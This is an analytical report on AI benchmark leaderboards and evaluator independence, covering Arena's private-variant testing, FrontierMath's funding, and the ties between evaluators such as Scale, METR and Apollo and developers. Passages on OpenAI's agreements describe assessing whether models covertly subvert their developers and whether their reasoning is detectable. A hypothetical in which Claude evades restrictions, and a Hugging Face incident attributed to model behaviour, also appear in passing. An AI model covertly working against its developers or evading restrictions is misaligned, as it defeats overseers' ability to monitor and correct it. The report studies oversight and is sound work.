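To limit the leak through developers' computers, Scale by default lets a model enter a ranking only the first time its developer receives that ranking's prompts. Scale may make an exception for a major launch, but it greys out the entry and notes the risk. The rule is a good one, but a developer that releases a new model every few months quickly uses up its one default entry. Scale therefore has to keep writing new prompts, and scores on them aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

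Scale paid for the leaderboards itself. On the day it launched them, it also put its paid testing platform, Scale Evaluation, on general sale, so the free rankings advertise that platform. Scale said it planned to have trusted third parties review its work. Even with such a review, its claim that the private sets "can't be gamed" is too strong, because Scale also sells training data to developers, and Meta, whose models SEAL ranks, has owned almost half of Scale since 2025.

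### Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

Artificial Analysis's ranking depends on which benchmarks its index includes and how it weights them. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on science, and model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 73. If science counts for 60% of the index, B leads by 73.6 to 72. Both weightings are valid, but a bank that doesn't need a model for coding or science learns little from either ranking.

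Faults in a benchmark also affect any index that includes it. Artificial Analysis improved its index by dropping SWE-bench Pro, but such a change can alter a model's score even if the model is the same. Only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

Vals AI writes its own tasks, so it has the same problem as Scale, which is that the more tasks it publishes, the sooner developers can train on them. Both companies publish their rankings for free and sell private work to developers and businesses.

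### Arena's votes

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, has no fixed task set to leak because its visitors write the prompts and vote on the answers. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's co-founder and chief executive, reports more than 82 million votes so far.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also used for sports and video games. A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Bradley-Terry instead gives each model a rating *R*, and the ratings determine how likely one model is to beat another:

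chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Adjacent models near the top of the ranking are often so close that most visitors would not notice the difference.

Human voters have some of the same biases as judge models. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same maker, or the model itself, had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. Since June 2026 it has also ranked agents,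 using preferences and signals such as file downloads and retries.

Developers can train for Arena even though its prompts change every day. Arena releases some of its conversations, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular there.

Arena earns its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 for developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analysis of how their models do with Arena's visitors, plus samples of the feedback behind it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the service's annualised revenue at $100 million in June, up from $30 million in December, though customers pay by use and could stop at any time. Arena ranks models from its own customers, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to an LMArena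 press release, and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in The Information.

### Meta's 27 variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied how developers used Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined public and private records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025 to see which unnamed models were on it.

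"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a developer could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena at once, look at the scores, and publish only the one it preferred. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if the variants are equally good, because each rating comes from a limited number of votes and so contains some error. Any one variant has only about a 2% chance of a rating at least two standard errors too high. With 27 equally good variants whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets such a rating is 46%, and the highest rating is on average 2.0 standard errors too high.

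For a model that meets well-established opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347 ÷ √*n* points after *n* votes, ignoring ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
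| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An excess of 22 points would barely matter to a user, who would prefer the model 53% of the time instead of 50%, but it could matter a lot to a ranking. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

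In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the best one raises the score more than it would if they were identical. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The best-scoring variant will then score about 37 points above the average, with 24 points coming from a higher true rating and 13 from luck. Singh and colleagues also tried different variants, using two versions of a larger model that looked about equally good on their own tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

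### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our response* disputes the size of the effect. Arena calculates that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. The simple formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

Arena is also right that the result of one of the paper's simulations depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. Singh and colleagues give that result as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If scores are normally distributed, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

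Arena's answer on the duplicate model is weaker. Arena points out that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so they don't show a real difference. That is true, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. Arena's first response, on social media, stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that this skipped over the selection problem.

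Fresh votes dilute the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the chosen variant starts with 1,000 private votes and an excess of 22 points, another 2,000 votes after release reduce the excess to about seven, and 10,000 reduce it to two. If Arena discards the private votes, the excess disappears at once. Fresh votes don't remove the real part of the gain, which Arena regards as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the model Arena's voters like best may not be the best for anyone else, and a rival that tested only one variant couldn't choose among several.

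Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

The two sides also disagree about access to data. A developer can see the visitor's prompt each time its model appears in a comparison, which is useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of comparisons. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

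To test whether Arena's data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of it. When Arena conversations made up 70% of the training mix instead of none, the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a judge model, so the result doesn't carry over to its live votes. Singh and colleagues had already argued that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena's. I think the experiment shows that training on Arena's data helps with Arena-style prompts, but not how much it would raise a leading model's rating.

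Arena also said that it treats developers equally and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere employed eight of the paper's 13 authors. They disclose this and say they began the study after Cohere's model seemed to appear too rarely. Some of Cohere's private tests were part of the study.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 it began labeling a model's score preliminary if the developer had tested the model anonymously. The label stays until enough people vote on the public version. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. Once Arena starts testing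 a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

The paper's main recommendations had less success. The table compares them with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation in the paper | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena sends private scores to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
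| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several variants, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Show uncertain models more often, whoever made them | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can still test 27 variants and release one. Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may fall, but they can't estimate how inflated it is without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

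### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, an Epoch AI test that looked private when it appeared in November 2024. The funding became public after OpenAI announced in December that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when no other model had reached 2%.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study solutions that were unavailable to its rivals.

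Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to name it as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch but received consent only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. Those details came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the link to OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically.

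Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In his reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Such an agreement is hard for outsiders to check, and it rules out only training. A developer could still use the solutions to choose between two versions of a model, or to decide what sort of mathematics to train on next. OpenAI staff have denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and there is no evidence that they did.

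The holdout set was supposed to settle such doubts, but Epoch was still finishing it when o3's score came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set.

A test on 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage from having seen the solutions. If a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen, it would have to solve about six or fewer of the other 50 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A true drop from 25% to 18% would probably go unnoticed.

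Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements. Disclosure lets readers discount a score, but it doesn't give other developers the same access. When Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems, OpenAI was the only developer that could have checked most of the answers.

### A simulation of private test sets

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI market to see whether users would be happier if every test were private, since nobody can run that experiment on the real market. The simulated market has six developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and the media, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Thirteen benchmarks, each testing a different mixture of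 these areas, produce the public scores.

Language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, and decided each month how to spend their money. A second version of the simulation replaced the language models with fixed rules. Customers followed rules in both versions, and their satisfaction depended on how strong a developer's model was in the abilities they needed, regardless of its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the test.

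When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models. With fixed rules, it shrank on nine and widened on four.

The result follows from how the simulation defines a private benchmark, as one that tests a somewhat different mixture of abilities from the one its public description suggests. Suppose a clinical test is described as 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a developer has 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. The developer scores 0.605. If the private tasks are really split evenly, it scores 0.65, although its model is no more useful to a doctor. The simulated developers had also invested in reasoning, because most of the benchmarks rewarded it more than knowledge.

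A private test could plausibly go wrong this way, and outsiders would struggle to spot it because they can't see the tasks. But the researchers built the mismatch into the simulation, and when they made the tests private and kept the mixture the same, the stable pattern disappeared. In the version with fixed rules, the changed scoring accounted for at least 93% of the effect, and changes in what developers invested in accounted for almost none. The simulation is therefore little evidence for or against the usual argument for secrecy, that developers who can't see the test will build better models.

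Dave and colleagues say their simulation is a way to generate hypotheses and doesn't predict any real market. It can show that an effect follows from stated assumptions, and which of them it needs. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the initial set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps stopped widening in the version with fixed rules. When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides. The simulation can't show how often real private tests have the mismatch, because the researchers chose the mismatch's size and direction.

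A vendor that has both public and withheld tasks, as Scale does for SWE-bench Pro, could check whether the two sets rank models in the same order. Where the rankings differ, it could check which one better matches its customers' experience with the models.

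## What independence means, tested on real vendors

When a vendor keeps its tasks private, readers can't check the score, so they have to decide whether to trust the vendor. Most vendors that test AI models call themselves independent, but one may mean that no developer owns it, and another only that it chose its own test methods.

Suppose the bank has two models left on its shortlist, and each developer sends it a report in which an outside evaluator praises the model's resistance to attack. The bank can't repeat either test, but it can ask who owns each evaluator, who paid for the work, and whether the developer could have changed the report before the bank saw it.

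### External, competent and neutral

An external evaluator works outside the organisation that built the system. That guarantees little independence, since a one-person firm whose only client is the developer still counts as external.

A competent evaluator has the skill to do the job, which an independent one may lack. For example, a student with no ties to anybody could test the bank's agent and miss most of its faults.

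A neutral evaluator has no stake in the result. Sardana's comparison of hallucination detectors was independent of Patronus AI, whose Lynx it tested, but it wasn't neutral because it was linked to Cleanlab, a rival vendor. The bank's complaints staff know the refund rules better than any consultant, but they also have a stake in the result, because an agent that passes the test might replace them.

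Independence means that nobody with a stake in the result can steer the evaluator's choices or its report. A neutral evaluator can still lack independence, for example if the developer edits the report before publication.

Developers often use "independence" more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, supplement a developer's expertise and add "methodological independence". OpenAI describes independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. This is valuable because a second team with its own tasks may notice a fault that the first team's tasks cannot reveal. But an evaluator that chooses all its own methods can still lose its next contract over a harsh report.

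### Five conditions

Independence is a relationship between an evaluator and a particular developer, so an evaluator can be independent of one developer but not another. Five conditions cover most of the ways a developer can influence an evaluator.

**Ownership.** If a developer owns part of its evaluator, it profits when the evaluator does. It may also be able to appoint the evaluator's managers or see what the evaluator learns about rivals.

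**Revenue.** If an evaluator with 40 staff earns $4 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer, losing that client could eliminate 16 jobs. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the findings, but it can't easily stop a developer from declining to renew. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Other business between the two companies also matters and may be worth far more than the evaluation fee. Determining whether such pressure changes findings requires evidence about results.

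Evaluators need access to the model, computing power and time. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They distinguished between deciding what a test covers and controlling the computers, data, money and model access it needs. No evaluator that controlled only what its tests covered got beyond partial independence. This follows partly from their definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can choose, run, publish and continue its tests without a provider's approval.

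Their cases still show what a lack of control looks like. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any model. Adan and colleagues treat a charity's grant as money the evaluator controls, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

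Independence depends partly on who decides what is published and when. If the developer can remove evidence from a report, readers may still see the evaluator's conclusion but be unable to judge it.

Evaluators and developers hire from each other. A tester who holds a developer's shares or hopes to work there has a personal interest in the outcome. The developer also gains influence if it chooses which testers may enter its building and which employees they may interview.

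### What existing rules require

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for individual third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. They must also be open about their methods.

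Under AEF-1, a test doesn't count as independent just because outsiders ran it. If the bank gave a consultant one afternoon and 50 fixed questions, the test would be external but would fail the standard on access, time and scope. According to NPR, the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates models. Evaluators know what an evaluation needs, but they also benefit when developers have to provide it.

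Inspectors of factories and machinery have had independence rules for much longer. ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, which examine such things as products, plants and processes and usually report whether they meet stated requirements. The 2012 edition sorted these bodies into three types, which Cenosco, a software vendor, summarises roughly as follows:

- Type A is a third party.
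- Type B is a separate part of an organisation that inspects only for its parent.
- Type C is part of an organisation that also does other work, with safeguards to keep the inspection separate.

According to European Accreditation, the association of European bodies that approve inspectors, a type A body and its personnel may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what the body inspects, or take part in doing so.

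A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The new edition merges types B and C into "type non-A". In the final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment*, the two types reflect how independent an inspector is, but both have the same duty to be impartial. The draft defines impartiality as objectivity about an inspection's outcome, which is close to neutrality. A company's own inspectors may therefore do legitimate work, as long as nobody presents them as type A.

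Under the draft, inspectors have to watch for threats to their impartiality from ownership, staff, finances, contracts and marketing. These relationships don't always threaten impartiality, but when one does, the inspector must remove or minimise the threat and demonstrate how. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) includes a possible format for the risk analysis. AI evaluators could easily publish a similar analysis.

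The draft also allows a manufacturer to lend the inspector its tools, but makes the inspector alone responsible for their suitability and calibration. An AI evaluator often works on the developer's computers and tests whatever version the developer supplies. By analogy, the evaluator should confirm for itself that customers will get the same version and that nobody has changed the settings.

The inspection standard does little to make findings public, because information about the client is confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release. A type A inspector could meet every requirement and write a damning report that the public never sees, so AI evaluation needs a separate condition on publication.

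The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 deals mainly with money. It concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some staff-like access. The signatories asked that no frontier company, meaning a developer of the most capable models, own an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with one. They also asked that the evaluator's pay not depend on its findings. Someone still has to decide how much business is "significant".

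### Scale AI and Promptfoo

Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on AI models. Scale therefore has ownership and staff ties to a developer whose models it ranks. It also ranks models from Anthropic and Google, for which it is a supplier that a competitor partly owns.

Meta's large stake in Scale matters most in Scale's private testing. When a developer hires Scale to examine an unreleased model, Scale learns the model's weaknesses. Scale can promise not to share them with Meta, but the developer has no simple way to check.

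Scale has a second conflict of interest, which predates Meta's investment, because it sells training data to the developers whose models it tests. Before a sale, it gains from finding weaknesses that its data could fix, and afterward it gains from showing that the data worked. The reliability of a public claim that a model has improved on Scale's tests therefore depends partly on whether Scale also supplied the data.

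Under the September letter, Scale would fail on other business, and on ownership too if a large minority stake counts.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo looks simpler because OpenAI will own all of it. When Promptfoo tests OpenAI's own models for OpenAI, it will resemble a type B inspector. When it sells security tests to a bank that is comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, it will be closer to type C, and the bank will need to know how the two jobs are kept separate.

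The comparison can mislead even if nobody rigs it. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of attacks they haven't seen before. One developer trains its model on 60% of the attacks in the collection and cuts the failure rate on those to 2%. That model now fails on 5.2% of the full collection (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%), so it looks almost twice as safe as its rival, even though both still fail on 10% of new attacks.

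Any developer can train on Promptfoo's open-source attacks, so OpenAI's advantage would come only from attacks that Promptfoo keeps for paying customers. The bank can also check each attack and reply for itself, which leaves the owner less room to influence the results than a private ranking would. The bank should still write a few dozen attacks of its own and keep them out of the shared collection.

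Cisco's purchase of Galileo and Dynatrace's of Arize raise fewer of these worries, since neither buyer competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build leading models. They might favour their own monitoring products, but they have little reason to favour one model over another. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would have been a harder case if OpenAI had bought it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

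### Accenture's Faculty inside Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, so the arrangement passes the ownership test, but their other business together complicates its independence. Stanciuc reports that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

If Faculty found that Claude evades its restrictions in one run out of 50, the finding would create work for Anthropic and embarrass the Accenture consultants who recommended Claude to their clients. The September letter's ban on other significant business would plainly exclude Accenture.

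The type A test gives a less clear answer. Accenture uses Claude and brings it into client companies, which looks a lot like use and supply. But disqualifying evaluators for use alone would leave hardly any, since they now rely on AI models for much of their analysis. It is easier for an inspector to avoid owning the lift it inspects than for an AI evaluator to avoid using AI. The better test is whether the evaluator earns money when customers adopt the model. Accenture does, but a non-profit that pays for a subscription doesn't.

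Accenture's size is also an advantage. A specialist with 40 staff might not survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Accenture has plenty of other clients and a reputation to protect with them. It can probably recruit testers faster than the small non-profits. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent.

Accenture may not remain the only outside evaluator. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was talking with METR and other non-profits about trying "elements" of embedded evaluation, which the non-profits would fund themselves, CNBC reports. If they test some of the same behaviour as Faculty, readers could compare a paid evaluator's findings with those of evaluators Anthropic doesn't pay.

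### METR

METR scores best on revenue, because its money comes from donors, but it depends on developers for nearly everything else it needs.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's private reasoning, and answered questions about internal use and monitoring. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. The companies couldn't change METR's judgement, but they could withhold some of the evidence behind it. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can take it into account.

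METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was limited by time. The three investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is 18 person-days if all three attended every day. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR did this work unpaid, but the time on site looks short by the standard of AEF-1.

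Critics also look beyond direct payment. Bak-Coleman's question about who funds the AI Evaluator Forum's members applies to METR as well. METR's funding rule excludes AI companies and their executives, but as worded it would allow a gift from an investor who holds shares in an AI company. Such a donor would have no contract with METR to cancel, but could stop giving. METR can best answer this criticism by naming its large donors and stating which of them have holdings in developers.

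Staff ties to developers are harder to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and few people learn to test the most capable models without having worked at a developer or alongside one. Excluding everyone with that background would make testing organizations more independent but much less competent. A more practical rule is recusal, which keeps testers off projects that involve a recent employer or a company whose shares they hold.

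METR's recent work on Anthropic is some evidence that METR doesn't protect its friends there. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings alarmed many people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. But one uncomfortable report doesn't show that METR has never softened another.

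### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

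Apollo has the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days. They will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Mowshowitz sets out the four claims that they will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
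3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, Apollo's team needs to see how OpenAI rewarded the model and how the model responded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, lists the relevant code and datasets, training run results with their rewards and available reasoning, and the ability to question checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

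Access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects what readers can judge.

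A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo may publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because stories told over lunch can be wrong and a published mistake would damage both organisations. But it also gives OpenAI a veto over anything that people know but no document records. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn that it concerned a monitor. The engineer would also have to expect management to hear the story.

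The other three agreements vary:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model gets rewards for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps. It may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones.
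- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire may do a lot for safety by helping OpenAI's engineers find faults, but a firm that helps fix a model is poorly placed to tell the public whether the model is fixed. Scale is in a similar position after selling the training data.

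Reports on the agreements give far more detail about access than about money. METR's rule implies that it takes no fee. Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, so OpenAI is probably paying it. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and outside its evaluation contracts it takes no grants or investment from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Nobody with a financial interest in such an organisation works on its evaluation. These rules match the September letter's requests on money fairly closely, but they still allow evaluation fees, and Venkatasubramanian's worry about lost business applies to those fees.

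In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with owners and a stated public purpose. Its policy on accepting investment now matters more because it can sell shares.

### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Most of the criticism concerns the gap between the September promise and the November terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

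OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. That addresses the objection that the list is closed, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without a manager finding out.

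In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, CNBC reports. Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make employees more cautious about telling Apollo anything awkward.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and that the terms differ between assessors. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had ideally wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

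OpenAI says it fitted the access to each evaluation. That is a fair reason for some of the differences, since Transluce doesn't need the training code to judge whether a set of tests has gaps. It is a weaker reason for giving METR less access than METR thought its evaluation needed. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is opening some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. The claim about standards is a little generous to OpenAI, because AEF-1 already covers access, time and control over scope for outside evaluations in general.

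Even so, the agreements improve on what evaluators had before. Apollo argued in a September post that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Its team can now query earlier versions and see the training rewards. The post also called for employee-level access, which Apollo didn't get. Apollo accepted the narrower terms as a first step, and a small evaluator could hardly have insisted on more, since the only alternative was less access.

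### The cases side by side

The table applies the five conditions to each vendor in relation to the developer named in the first column.

| Vendor and developer | Ownership | Revenue | Access | Publication | Staff ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and Meta | Meta owns almost half | Sells both tests and training data to developers | Developer supplies unreleased models | Scale publishes its rankings; private results go to the client | Scale's founder now leads Meta's model work |
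| Promptfoo and OpenAI | OpenAI is the buyer | Customers and its new owner | Customers choose which models to test | Customers see and keep their own results | Its team joins OpenAI |
| Faculty and Anthropic | Accenture owns it | Anthropic pays; Accenture also profits when clients adopt Claude | From inside Anthropic, with no standard for how much | No agreed standard for reporting | Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude |
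| METR and developers generally | Non-profit | Donors; nothing from AI companies | Only with the developer's consent | In its 2026 risk report, companies approved non-public facts | Founder once worked at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Takes no investment from companies it evaluates | Normally paid a market fee | Agreed claims and models, for four months | Own conclusions; OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence | Recusal rule; OpenAI selects interviewees |
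| Transluce and OpenAI | Non-profit | Unclear | Models and documents approved in advance | Terms unclear | OpenAI approves the researchers it may speak to |
| Goodfire and OpenAI | Reportedly refused an offer from OpenAI | Unclear | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public | Its researchers work alongside OpenAI's |

None of the seven vendors meets all five conditions, but counting the failures would be misleading. METR does well on ownership and revenue, but a developer can prevent an evaluation by refusing it access to a model. Promptfoo does as badly as possible on ownership, yet a bank that writes its own attacks and reads the replies can get a trustworthy result from it, because the bank controls the tasks and sees the evidence.

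When the bank can't check a report on its own, what the evaluator publishes deserves the closest look. An evaluator with financial ties that publishes its tasks, failures and number of attempts gives the bank something to verify, whereas the bank has to rely on the reputation of an evaluator without such ties that publishes only a paragraph.

Apollo's two reports should give an early indication of how OpenAI uses its powers. Apollo has said the reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and it may state where OpenAI removed evidence or declined to confirm a finding. A report with two small removals and no refusals would suggest that the restrictions are mostly about trade secrets. If Apollo instead reports that it couldn't establish whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because OpenAI withheld the records or wouldn't confirm what its staff had said, readers will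 know that this part of the safety case still depends on OpenAI's own claims.

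## Whether payment by the developer biases findings

Most evaluators have some tie to the developers whose models they test, but the bank doesn't yet know whether those ties change the reports it receives. An evaluator with a strong incentive to please its client may still write an honest report, and a favourable report may simply mean that the model is good.

### The argument that payment causes bias

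People who distrust developer-pays evaluation usually rely on four premises:

1. The developer chooses its evaluator and can replace it.
2. The evaluator wants future work.
3. The test methods leave room for judgement.
4. Readers can't check the result.

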